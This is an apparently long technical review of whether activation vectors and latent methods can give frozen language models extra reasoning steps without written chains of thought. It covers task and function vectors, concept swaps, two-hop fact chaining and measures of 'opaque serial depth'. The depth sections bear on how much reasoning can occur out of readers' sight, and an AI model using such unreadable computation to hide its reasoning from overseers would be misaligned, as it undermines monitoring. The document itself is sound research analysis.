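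This result also does not seem to carry over to harder tasks. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), prefixes trained for a randomly initialised GPT-2 did barely better than always choosing the most common label.

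## Testing whether later layers compute from the edited state

The last-layer vector that favoured "To" raised a model's accuracy although no later layer could compute anything from it. The same can happen with task vectors, which are activations taken from a prompt with worked examples and used to make the model do the task without them. Earlier methods insert the vector inside the network, but Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, change the state only after the last layer. They run the model on 256 unlabelled questions with and without 30 worked examples, then fit a linear map that predicts how the examples change the final state.

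This correction raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on eight text-classification benchmarks from 63.5% to 75.5%. The best earlier method reached 70.8%, and using the worked examples themselves reached 82.7%. The added computation came from the fitted map, which has 4,096 × 4,096 parameters of its own.

So a corrected answer isn't enough to show a state write. In the example with two lookup tables, simply pushing the model towards the answer 000 would give the same answer as replacing the stored value 010 with 001. The two edits can be told apart by changing the prompt to use another table d instead of c. A model that uses the edited value will then answer d(001), while a push towards 000 will still produce 000.

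### Eight states and four moves

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, based an experiment on this principle. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a list of moves through eight states and write down the state after each move.

In one version, the states behave like the quaternions ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, whose product can depend on the order of multiplication, so ij = k but ji = −k. The prompts use arbitrary letters instead of these symbols. Each move multiplies the current state from the left by i, j, −i or −j. Starting from 1, the moves i and then j lead to −k, while j and then i lead to k. A model can work out everything except the sign by counting moves, but to get the sign it has to keep track of their order. The other version uses the eight symmetries of a square, where part of the state also depends on the order of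 the moves.

The model writes the letter and the sign as separate tokens. Suppose it has just reached −k. Shih and colleagues change the residual stream at the sign token, at layer 12 of 28, so that it resembles the stream for k:

h′ = h + Π(μ(k) − μ(−k))

Here μ(s) is the average stream in state s, and Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies in 16 chosen dimensions out of 3,584. This is what makes it a rank-16 edit. The text still shows −k, so the written and stored states now disagree, and the next state reveals which one the model uses:

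| Next move | Next state from −k, as written | Next state from k, as edited |
|---|---|---|
| i | j | −j |
| j | −i | i |

The next sign matched the edited state in 80% of cases for the quaternions and 91% for the square. When edits of the same rank were made in random dimensions, or in dimensions perpendicular to the chosen ones, it matched in only about 2% of cases, because the model kept following the written state. Editing one dimension was enough for the quaternions, and editing two was enough for the square.

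### Ruling out a supplied answer

An edit that only made a minus sign more likely would give the right result when the next move is i but the wrong one when it is j. The move-swap control tests for this by changing the next move while keeping the edited state fixed. The model gave the sign that fits the actual move more often than the one that fits the alternative move. The difference was 57 percentage points for the quaternions and 68 for the square.

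The prompt lists all the moves in advance, so the model may have started to work out the next state by the time it writes the current one. A state copied from another run could then carry that run's next answer. To test for this, Shih and colleagues ran a conflicting-continuation control, in which they copied states from runs where the next sign was wrong for the current prompt. The model followed the current move 80% of the time for the quaternions and 90% for the square. In the remaining cases, it followed the copied run's continuation.

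These controls cannot rule out an edit that makes later layers reverse the sign they had already worked out, because in both versions reversing the sign of a state always reverses the sign of the next state, whatever the move. The lookup tables would provide a stricter test. Replacing 010 with 001 and replacing it with 110 lead to unrelated answers, and no general instruction to reverse the result would produce both.

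### The weights had to change first

Shih and colleagues also applied the edit to the original model and to a version fine-tuned on the same moves and final answers but without the intermediate states. In both, the next sign matched the edited state about half the time, as expected by chance. Mistral 7B trained on written states also followed the edit, in 93% of cases for the quaternions and 94% for the square, while its two comparison versions stayed near 50%.

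Training on written states had therefore created both the usable sign and the rule that updates it. For the quaternions, a simple classifier read the next sign from the trained model's activations with 97% accuracy, but was barely above chance on the comparison models (52% to 54%). For the square, its accuracy on the comparison models was already about 75%, so training strengthened something partly present.

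This is the best evidence so far that an added vector can act as a state that later layers compute from. It is not evidence that an edit can install a new computation, because LoRA training put the operation into the weights and the edit supplied only one of its inputs. Shih and colleagues also calculated the edit from recorded averages rather than finding it by gradient descent.

The main results also cover only one step, starting from a correct record of states that the experimenters supplied. When the model wrote its own record, Shih and colleagues kept only the runs that were correct up to the edit, which were 46% of runs for the quaternions and 77% for the square. The next sign followed the edit in 66% and 90% of these runs, and the final answer did in 72% and 85%. The model writes the altered next state into its text and can read it from there in later steps, so the experiment doesn't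 show that one edit can start a chain of several operations in a single forward pass.

### A different vector with a similar effect

Function vectors are task vectors built from the outputs of a few attention heads. Shih and colleagues built one for the sign in the quaternion task and added it at the same layer and token as the rank-16 edit. The function vector produced the intended next sign in 64% of held-out cases, fairly close to the edit's 80%.

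The function vector changes the stream quite differently from the rank-16 edit. It is 2.19 times as long, and the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.25. Between 6% and 13% of the function vector's squared length lies in the 16 dimensions that hold the sign. Shih and colleagues conclude that the vector is not a direct write into those dimensions, though later layers could still convert it into one.

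However, the function vector is so long that it still moves the state about half as far along the direction of the rank-16 edit as the edit itself does (2.19 × 0.25 ≈ 0.55). That movement might account for much of the function vector's success. Adding only the part of the function vector outside the 16 dimensions would show whether that part does anything useful.

### Function vectors and the model's own states

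Ordinary language tasks have no known update rule to test, so Shih and colleagues instead asked whether a successful function vector recreates the state the model reaches by itself when it sees correct examples.

The researchers used prompts with ten worked examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations, and a shuffled version of each in which the same answers followed the wrong words. To build the vector, they looked for attention heads whose average output from correct prompts helped most when inserted into shuffled ones, then averaged the outputs of the best heads over 45 correct prompts. They tested the vector on the shuffled versions of 64 new prompts per model.

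The score measures how far a change raises the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong answer from the same list. For the reference effect, they copied the states at the last prompt position from the correct run into the shuffled run, at the chosen layer and every later one. All the figures are percentages of that effect:

| Change to the shuffled run | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, English to Spanish |
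|---|---|---|
| Correct run's state, one layer only | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Function vector at its effective length | 54 | 82 |
| Function vector at the natural length | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Natural difference, stretched to the vector's length | 61 | −10 |
| Function vector for another task, same length | 67 | −3 |
| Random direction, same length | 18 | −32 |

The natural length is the distance between the model's own states in the correct and shuffled runs. The effective function vector is 77 times the typical natural length in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Copying the model's own state at a single layer produces under 2% of the reference effect, and so does the function vector when shortened to the natural length. At these layers, the vector therefore works in some way other than restoring the state that correct examples produce.

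The choice of layer may be the reason. Shih and colleagues added the vectors after layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but built them from attention heads that are all in layer 13 or later. The last prompt position may have received very little information about the task by layer 8, which would explain both why the natural difference is so small and why copying it has no effect. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the model might form a task state later in the network or at other positions. Copying the state just after those attention heads would be a fairer test.

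When the vectors have equal length, only the one for the right task helps Llama, so size alone isn't enough. In Qwen, a vector for another task works at least as well as the right one. The scoring may partly explain this, because both candidate answers are past-tense verbs. A change can therefore score well by tying the answer more closely to the verb in the question, without conveying anything about tense.

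Shih and colleagues made two further checks, using more tasks. One was to subtract the vector at a later layer, which should do little harm if early layers have already turned it into a lasting task state. They tested seven vectors per model, and in all 14 cases the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network. The earliest layers at which the effect survived were 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. This is only moderate evidence against an early conversion, because subtracting such a long vector from a state that no longer contains it would itself be a large disturbance.

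They also assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. A vector that meant "choose the correct answer" should favour whichever label is now correct. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. But part of the vector's effect stayed with the same label after the swap, and the part that depended on the assignment favoured the wrong label in both models.

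All the results in the table come from one task and one layer per model, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. These results can't show whether the model, the task or the layer causes the difference between Qwen and Llama, or how function vectors behave in general.

### Tasks that run in both directions

Although the copies at layers 7 and 8 failed, copying a natural state at a single layer can work well in other settings. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a task vector that is the model's own state at the last arrow of a prompt such as "a → A, b → B, c →". They place it at the arrow of a new prompt without examples. In Llama 7B, this gave the right capital letter 91% of the time, compared with 100% for ten worked examples.

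Dong and colleagues propose that such a vector acts like a single worked example, mixed from all the examples in the original prompt. They derive this for simplified transformers without the softmax step, where attention treats each example as an input vector xᵢ and an output vector yᵢ and estimates the map between them as

W ∝ Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

A single example (x, y) gives W = yxᵀ, a rank-one matrix that maps any input q to y(x·q), so every output is a multiple of y. With ten examples, W can combine up to ten independent directions.

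A rank-one map W fails at tasks that run in both directions, such as changing "a" to "A" and "A" to "a". If W turns x into y and y back into x, then x and y must be multiples of the same vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1. So either y = x, which is copying, or y = −x, which Dong and colleagues compare to finding antonyms.

They tested this prediction in Llama 7B by mixing examples from both directions. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

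| Mixed task | Ten worked examples | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 100 | 55 |
| English and French | 54 | 35 |
| English and Spanish | 64 | 43 |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 80 | 41 |
| Present and past tense | 52 | 33 |
| Singular and plural | 76 | 51 |
| Antonyms | 83 | 73 |
| Copying a letter | 100 | 98 |

Letter case gives the clearest result. The task vector scored over 90% in each direction separately, but on the mixed task it usually produced the right letter and chose the case almost at random. The translation and past-tense results are harder to interpret because the worked examples themselves often failed. Copying and antonyms are exceptions, as the theory predicts.

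The theory can't apply literally to a full language model, though. A rank-one map couldn't turn 26 letters into 26 different capitals either, since all its outputs lie along one line, yet the task vector produced the right capital 91% of the time. Real layers also add their output to the state instead of replacing it, which makes a rank-one change much more powerful. Suppose a unit vector u marks letter case, so that u·x is positive for capitals and negative for lowercase letters. The map x − 2(u·x)u keeps the letter and reverses its case, although the term it adds to x has rank one.

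A simpler explanation is that the vector selects an operation stored in the weights. The model presumably has separate operations for making a letter upper case and lower case, and a state taken from mixed examples might select either one. Antonyms would work because finding an opposite is the same operation in both directions.

The frozen model performed the letter-case task perfectly with ten examples, so the vector failed to elicit an ability the model already had. Dong and colleagues took their vectors from recorded states, so gradient descent might still find a better one. They also tried inserting several vectors at once. On mixed tasks in Llama 13B, with four worked examples also in the prompt, accuracy was 67% without a vector, 70% with one and 73% with five. If a lack of rank were the main obstacle, one might expect the additional vectors to have helped more.

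### Swapping an unspoken concept

The models that tracked signs were specially trained to write down their states. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers looked for similar stored values in the company's Claude models, which were not fine-tuned for these experiments.

For each word and layer, they calculated a direction in the residual stream that tends to make the model produce that word, immediately or later in the text. To find it, they calculated how a small change at that layer affects the final states at the current and all later positions, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. The average reflects the model's general tendency to use the word, regardless of the word's role in any one prompt.

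The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify a spider without naming it. In the middle layers, the direction for "spider" was strongly active. The researchers swapped the state's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant" at every token position across a range of layers, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

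On 50 such two-step questions, the swap made the expected new answer the most likely one in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "ant" might have contained a little of the answer "6", in which case the swap would only push the output directly towards "6". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap took effect. Swapping the intermediate concept worked about 17% earlier, as expected if the model looks up the number of legs afterwards.

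An experiment with countries comes closer to the move-swap control. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in exactly the same way in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and the model gave the correct answer for China each time. Neither a push towards a fixed answer nor a simple reversal could produce all three answers, so in this respect the test is stricter than the one with signs.

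The swap is also less reliable. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, it succeeded in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling its strength raised the number of successes to 101. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers, and most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present along its direction. The model may store small numbers in some other form.

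Some operations did not use the swapped value. In a test with a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An edit can therefore change the value that one operation uses without affecting another, even though both depend on the same fact. An experimenter who tested only text continuation would have concluded that the edit did nothing.

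### What a written state leaves undone

In each successful swap, the model's weights already contained the operation that followed. They stored the number of legs an ant has and the capital of China, and the edit only changed which animal or country the model looked up. Claude can also perform more than one such operation in a row, and a swap can intervene in that chain but doesn't create it. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the values 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in successively later layers.

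With the two lookup tables, an experimenter who writes 010 into the state is likewise computing g for the model. To install the chain, one fixed vector would have to make the model pass the result of g, whatever it is, to the place where c takes its input.

The Anthropic experiments hint that frozen weights may allow this kind of rerouting. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 text with lines of a fixed width. When the model was only continuing the text, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no number was active along the word directions. When they asked how many characters a line contained, the count appeared there and the model answered 46. The count also appeared when they asked for its first letter. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answers to 65 and "S", but not where the model broke its lines.

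So changing only the question made the same frozen model put a value into a form that other operations could use. A vector might do the same for the result of g. To test this, one could train a single vector for this purpose, then replace the intermediate value on unseen inputs and check whether the answer changes as c predicts.

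## Trying to obtain more reasoning steps without written reasoning

No published study appears to directly test whether an activation vector can give a pretrained language model the ability to reason in a single forward pass. To test this, researchers would choose a multi-step computation that the model fails at in one pass, fit one vector by gradient descent while keeping the model frozen, and check whether the model then performs the computation on unseen inputs. Small or unpublished attempts may exist, but the available evidence is mostly indirect.

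Petrov and colleagues came close with the prefix that made a small model sort digits and add 1 to each, combining two operations within a forward pass. But that model had been trained only on digits, and the prefix had 400 vectors. Mehrafarin and Konstas worked with pretrained language models, but they used the answer key to build a separate direction for each question, and on arithmetic the models went back to writing out steps. With Qwen, the rotation scored lower than chain of thought on multi-step arithmetic and on two tasks that follow five or seven objects through a series of swaps. These tasks require the model to update a value repeatedly, and copied states had also led Qwen to the right answer least often on them.

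*Thinking on the Fly* (2025) places several trainable vectors after the prompt of a frozen model and optimises them separately for each question, so the optimiser does part of the computation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports two activation edits on carrying digits in addition. One edited a learned subspace, and the other transferred short spans of the residual stream. Neither supported the simple causal account being tested, though the paper warns that this doesn't show the network lacks carry information.

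### The layers that remain after an edit

A vector added at layer ℓ of a model with L layers leaves L − ℓ layers to process it in that forward pass. If one table lookup takes five layers, a 32-layer model has room for six lookups in a row. An edit at layer 16 leaves room for three, and an edit at layer 29, where Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated LLaMA's state, leaves room for none.

Adding the vector at more token positions doesn't change this. Attention at layer 10 reads the other tokens' states after nine layers, so information can move to a later token or a later layer, but not to an earlier layer. More positions let the model do more computation in parallel without lengthening the longest sequence of operations. The same applies to the key-value cache, which stores each layer's keys and values for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them.

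The order of the layers matters as well as their number. Suppose the weights that look up c are in layers 8 to 12, and the value of g only appears in the stream at layer 15. None of the 17 remaining layers can look up c. An added vector can't move the weights, so it could only help if the model also stores c in a later layer or if the vector can make the model compute g earlier.

A written token avoids both problems because it enters the next forward pass at the first layer. If a 32-layer model writes ten tokens before its answer, the longest path to the answer has up to 11 × 32 = 352 layers. Only the choice of token passes from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next, but that is enough for a table lookup.

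### What the theory says about long and short chains

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that every problem a fixed-depth transformer can solve without a chain of thought belongs to a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. Each gate can count how many of its inputs are on.

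Following a chain of n lookup tables is probably outside this class if n can be arbitrarily large, though this depends on an unproved conjecture that most complexity theorists believe. A steered model has the same limit, since adding a fixed vector is just one more operation. With written steps, the model can do one lookup per forward pass and write down each value. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that enough written steps enlarge the class of problems a transformer can solve.

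None of this explains why a model would fail on two tables, because the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, and any task of fixed size is in TC⁰. Eight tables form 64 ordered pairs with eight inputs each, so a single table of 512 rows would answer every question. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that it is also unclear how much such bounds matter in practice for models with more than a hundred layers.

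Even long chains of steps can need less depth than they seem to. Merging sixteen tables in pairs gives eight, then four, two and one, so it takes four rounds instead of sixteen. Each round takes more work, because it merges whole tables rather than following a single value. The number of steps a person would write down is therefore a poor guide to how many layers a model needs.

### Counting serial operations

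Layers differ between architectures, so the number of layers is an inexact measure of serial computation. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead measures the length of the longest sequence of basic operations between two points that people can read, such as written tokens. A basic operation combines at most two numbers. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums added together.

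The calculated circuit depth is 4,490 operations for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. These figures are upper bounds because a shallower circuit might compute the same function.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a more specific rule for what counts as readable and slightly different basic operations. For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

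depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where d is the width of the residual stream, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 82 operations per layer and 2,624 in total. An edit at layer 16 leaves 1,312 of them, and an edit at layer 29 leaves 246.

Sheffield and colleagues found no open chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly in recent years. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

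Feeding unreadable states back into a model increases depth far more. DiffusionGemma, for example, revises a whole block of text over as many as 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates a bound of 608,016 if what passes between the rounds is unreadable, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model. If it is readable, DiffusionGemma's bound is only 1.1 times that of the ordinary model. (The figure of 21,235 exceeds 17,000 probably because it comes from an automatic tool, which gave results about 28% higher than hand calculation for Gemma 3.)

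Depth limits what a model could compute in one forward pass with any weights, but a particular set of weights may compute less than that limit allows. Researchers have trained models to do several written steps in a single forward pass, and Sheffield and colleagues note that this leaves the depth unchanged. The same layers can therefore perform more steps with different weights. A vector would have to produce a similar gain without changing the weights.

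An optimised activation may be able to use layers the model would otherwise leave unused, but only if their weights can do the missing step. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), harder problems did not shift the computation to deeper layers, and the models seemed to process everything with a fixed circuit and a fixed amount of computation. This fits poorly with the Anthropic experiment in which 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. The models and tasks differ, so the findings may both be right.

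### Facts that models fail to combine

Balesni and colleagues ran the best-controlled experiments on whether a model can chain two facts in a single pass. They invented people and places so that no model could have memorised the answers. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model then has to immediately answer the two-hop question "Where was Russ's spouse born?"

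They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 such pairs of facts, with 30 phrasings of each question. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written steps. They used the other 243 pairs to test whether the models had learned to chain facts in general.

All four models recalled the single facts, and they answered the new two-hop questions well when they wrote out the middle step. Without written steps, their accuracy was at chance. In the two open models, the correct answers were no more probable than answers shuffled among the questions.

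This result is discouraging for added vectors. Training could change the weights in every layer and included hundreds of examples of the two facts being chained, yet the models did not learn to chain new pairs. But the result isn't decisive, because the models had to learn the facts and the chaining in the same training run. A vector fitted to a model that already knows both facts would have an easier task.

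Balesni and colleagues then tested whether the facts were stored in the wrong order. They trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, so that the second lookup could use the result of the first. If order had been the only problem, even a random arrangement should have worked about half the time. Accuracy stayed at chance even with the facts in the correct order.

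They also tried to make the model represent the middle value, the spouse's name. During training, an extra loss rewarded the state after block 10 for resembling the name or for predicting it. The model learned to do this on the training questions but not on new ones, and two-hop accuracy did not improve. The extra loss rewarded only the first step and did not encourage later layers to use the name for another lookup.

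### Combinations that work

The same team found three settings in which models did chain facts without writing out their reasoning. In one, the two facts always appeared together in the same training document. The model may not be doing two lookups in this case, because it can learn to associate Russ and Showing directly if it often sees them together. In another, the prompt contained both facts among ten unrelated pairs. The model could then use attention to read the facts from the prompt, so it didn't have to retrieve them from its weights.

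In the third and most informative setting, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts that refer to real things, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and then asked who created that language. The model had learned the real fact, who created the language, in its original training. Across 17 sets of facts, it recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, which require both facts, although its fine-tuning had included no two-hop examples.

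Llama's weights therefore already supported some chaining, and the model succeeded in roughly a third of the cases where it knew both facts. A vector that raised the 20% could only be making this ability more reliable. In a test of a vector on the two lookup tables, it matters a lot whether the model learned them in its original training, learned them by fine-tuning or reads them in the prompt.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model stores the middle value in one form when it is the output of a lookup and needs it in another form as the input of the next. Let o(e) be the output form of an entity e and i(e) its input form. If the two differ by the same amount for every entity, so that

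i(e) ≈ o(e) + v

then a single added vector v could repair the connection. If the conversion is more complicated, such as a rotation, no fixed vector at that layer could perform it for every entity, though later layers might turn a constant shift into something more useful. Nobody seems to have measured the difference for a model that fails at chaining. It would be a cheap way to find out whether a search for such a vector is worthwhile.

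### Back-patching

An older paper, *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), repaired the reasoning chain in a different way. It studied questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" The model often identified John Lennon internally, but the later layers did not use this result. One explanation is that the name appeared only after the layers that could have looked up his spouse.

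To test this, they recorded the state at a later layer, ran the question again and inserted the recorded state at an earlier layer. This back-patching corrected some of the answers. The frozen weights could therefore already perform the second lookup, but its input had arrived too late.

Back-patching gives the model extra layers of processing as well as an inserted vector. If the state comes from layer 20 of a 32-layer model and goes in after layer 8, it has already passed through 20 layers and has another 24 ahead of it, making 44 in total. The inserted state also comes from the question itself, so a fixed vector can't replace it. A question counted as corrected if any of the tested pairs of layers gave the right answer, which makes the success rate closer to pass@k than to ordinary accuracy.

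Balesni and colleagues put both facts in the right layer order, and the model still did not connect them. This suggests that the late arrival of the intermediate answer isn't the only problem, at least for newly learned facts.

### Two and three steps in frontier models

Recent large models can chain facts in a single pass much more often than these small ones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research measured this in January 2026 with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, and answer immediately.

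| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Claude Opus 4 scored higher than its successor, Opus 4.5, so newer versions don't always improve. Both models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Adding a third step seems to reduce accuracy more than one would expect from the two-step results. If every step succeeded independently and equally often, 60% accuracy on two steps would imply about 46% on three, and 31% would imply about 17%. The comparison is rough because the two- and three-step questions involve different facts, but the shortfall would be consistent with a limit on how many lookups the layers can do in sequence, or with values getting lost between lookups.

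Greenblatt built a new set of questions to reduce the chance that models had memorised the answers or found shortcuts. Both are a serious concern with real-world facts, because a training document may state the combined fact directly. Balesni and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using invented facts, but these may make models look less capable than they are.

These scores make it harder to show that optimising a hidden activation gave a model a new computation, because a frontier model that fails on a particular two-step question can often answer others of the same kind.

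### Steering a model that reasons in vectors

The CODI method trains a model to replace its written chain of thought with a few vectors. At each latent step, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, so every step adds a full forward pass.

In a version of Llama 3.2 1B trained this way, some of these vectors hold intermediate results. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and then every member recruits 2 more. The third vector represented 8 and the fifth represented 16, which add up to the answer, 24. Replacing the fifth vector with an average vector for a different value produced the answer implied by that value in only a minority of cases, but much more often than a random vector did. This replacement is a state write, and the model's training had already given it the steps.

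Attempts to improve the same kind of model by steering were much less successful. The steering vectors were differences between the average hidden states at two latent steps. Adding them to the hidden states mostly lowered accuracy, and at the later steps they did about as well as random vectors. This isn't very surprising, because averaging over many problems cancels the numbers specific to each one, so what remains probably reflects the stage of the process more than the values a problem needs.

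Adding similar differences directly to the key-value cache gave mixed results. Some combinations of steps improved accuracy, others did worse than random vectors, and larger changes generally reduced accuracy. No difference improved accuracy both when added and when subtracted. The cache may have responded better partly because, in this model, the answer position reads the latent steps only through their cached keys and values. But with so many combinations, some would beat the unmodified model by luck. None of the vectors was fitted by gradient descent, so these results are weak evidence of what an optimised one could do.

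More latent steps don't guarantee a longer chain of reasoning. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested CODI on tasks with up to 31 hops and found only the last intermediate state in the model's computation, with no sign that it had worked out the earlier ones in order. CODI used the extra depth for a shortcut, sending the final input straight to the answer position and combining it there with the last intermediate state.

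### An encoder attached to a frozen model

Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues (2026) made the most successful attempt, *INTACT*, to add latent reasoning without changing the original weights. They trained a separate encoder network with 107 million weights to produce vectors for a frozen model, instead of fitting a vector.

The frozen model first reads the question. The encoder takes the model's final-layer states and produces a block of four vectors, which go into the input after the question. The model then processes the longer input, and the encoder uses the new states to produce the next block. After four blocks, or 16 vectors, the model writes its solution as ordinary text.

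In the first stage of training, each block learns to have the same effect on the model as one written step of a reference solution. The model predicts the rest of the solution after reading the written steps and again after reading the vectors, and the loss compares the two sets of predictions. A second loss keeps the model's writing close to what it would have written without the vectors. The second stage is reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers.

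On GSM8K, the results after both stages were:

| Frozen model | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy, INTACT | Tokens written, unmodified | Tokens written, INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.0% | 48.7% | 252 | 215 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.8% | 79.3% | 261 | 195 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.3% | 83.6% | 754 | 182 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 77.6% | 79.7% | 273 | 145 |

The 8B model's large gain is partly due to formatting. Without its usual chat template, this model often kept writing after giving its answer. With the template, the unmodified model scored 78.4%, which reduces the gain from 11.3 points to 5.2.

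INTACT shortens the written reasoning but doesn't replace it. Even the shortest responses average 145 tokens, which is enough to work through a school word problem. The results therefore don't show that the frozen model can do in one pass what it previously did in writing.

### What the encoder adds

INTACT also differs from a fixed vector in ways that matter for installation. Its encoder has its own weights, so it can do some of the reasoning itself. The encoder also produces different vectors for each question, and it adds serial depth by feeding information from the model's last layer back into its first. For the 8B model, the longest path to the first written token goes through the model's 32 layers five times and the encoder's six layers four times, a total of 184 layers instead of 32.

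The extra depth doesn't seem to be the main source of the gain. Tire and colleagues retrained the encoder to produce every block from the question alone, without using the model's processing of the earlier blocks. This reduced the longest path to 70 layers. Accuracy on GSM8K was 82.4%, compared with 84.4% for the same run of the full first-stage method. However, the model with the shallower prefix wrote 767 tokens on average instead of 269, and the extra text may have made up for some of the lost depth.

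Another control comes closer to a fixed vector. Tire and colleagues trained 16 vectors that were the same for every question, using the same losses as for the encoder. They did this with Llama 3.2 3B and a broader set of training problems, then tested on twelve benchmarks:

| | Mathematics | Science | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 68.8% | 57.4% | 42.6% |
| Same 16 vectors for every question | 70.9% | 64.6% | 48.5% |
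| INTACT | 71.1% | 73.6% | 61.6% |

In mathematics, where problems most clearly need several steps, the fixed vectors gave almost the entire gain. Fixed vectors can't contain a partial solution to a particular problem, so most of this gain must come from something that applies to all problems, such as a better way of writing solutions.

Tire and colleagues argue that, in mathematics, the vectors still carry information about the question. When they gave the 8B model a prefix made for a different question, its GSM8K accuracy fell to 70.9%, slightly below the unmodified model. This shows that the prefixes are specific to their questions. But a prefix with the wrong numbers could lower accuracy even if one with the right numbers would raise it very little.

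The encoder's advantage is much larger in science and commonsense, at 9 and 13 points. Something specific to the question clearly helps there. It could be reasoning by the encoder or knowledge in the model's final-layer states that the model would not otherwise have used, and the experiments don't separate the two.

On GSM8K, the unmodified Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.8% with its ordinary written solutions. The comparison methods scored lower without writing. Training the weights to give only the answer resulted in 38.3%. CODI, which also trains the weights but adds latent steps, reached 60.8%, and a method that runs a looped transformer over its own latent states reached 70.0%. Extra passes through the layers can recover a good part of the accuracy lost without writing when training adapts the weights to use them. Tire and colleagues did not test whether a frozen model could answer directly after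 reading their 16 vectors, which would be a much better test of reasoning without written steps.

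## How to read a failed optimisation

Suppose an experimenter fits one vector on thousands of two-table questions, and the frozen model still answers no better than chance. The weights may lack the computation, but a search that got stuck or a badly chosen layer would give the same result. The scores on training questions and on unseen ones help to narrow down the cause. (A seed, in the table below, sets a run's random choices, such as the starting vector and the order of the questions.)

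| Explanation | Training score | Score on unseen questions | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The optimiser got stuck | Low, or different for each seed | Low | Plant a working vector and see whether the search finds one |
| The layer or position was wrong | Low there, higher elsewhere | Low there | Repeat at other layers and positions |
| The vector was too short | Rises with the length limit | Usually rises too | Loosen the limit |
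| The vector drove the state out of range | Falls as the vector grows | Falls too | Shorten the vector and test unrelated text |
| One vector was too few | Middling, higher with more vectors | Close to the training score | Add vectors and compare with a LoRA |
| The vector memorised its training questions | High | Chance | Withhold whole pairs of tables |
| The metric missed the effect | Accuracy flat while the loss falls | Same | Read the probabilities and the outputs |
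| The weights lack the computation | Low, unless the vector can memorise | Chance | No single check |

Most of these explanations produce low scores on both sets, so comparing the two mainly identifies memorisation. The others need extra runs.

### Fitting one question, then many

In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) test ways to shorten a model's reasoning. They follow the useful rule of checking that a method works on a small training set it is free to overfit before asking whether it generalises. Their first attempts, which included imitating short solutions, did not shorten the reasoning without losing accuracy even on the training problems, so there was no point in asking why those methods failed to generalise.

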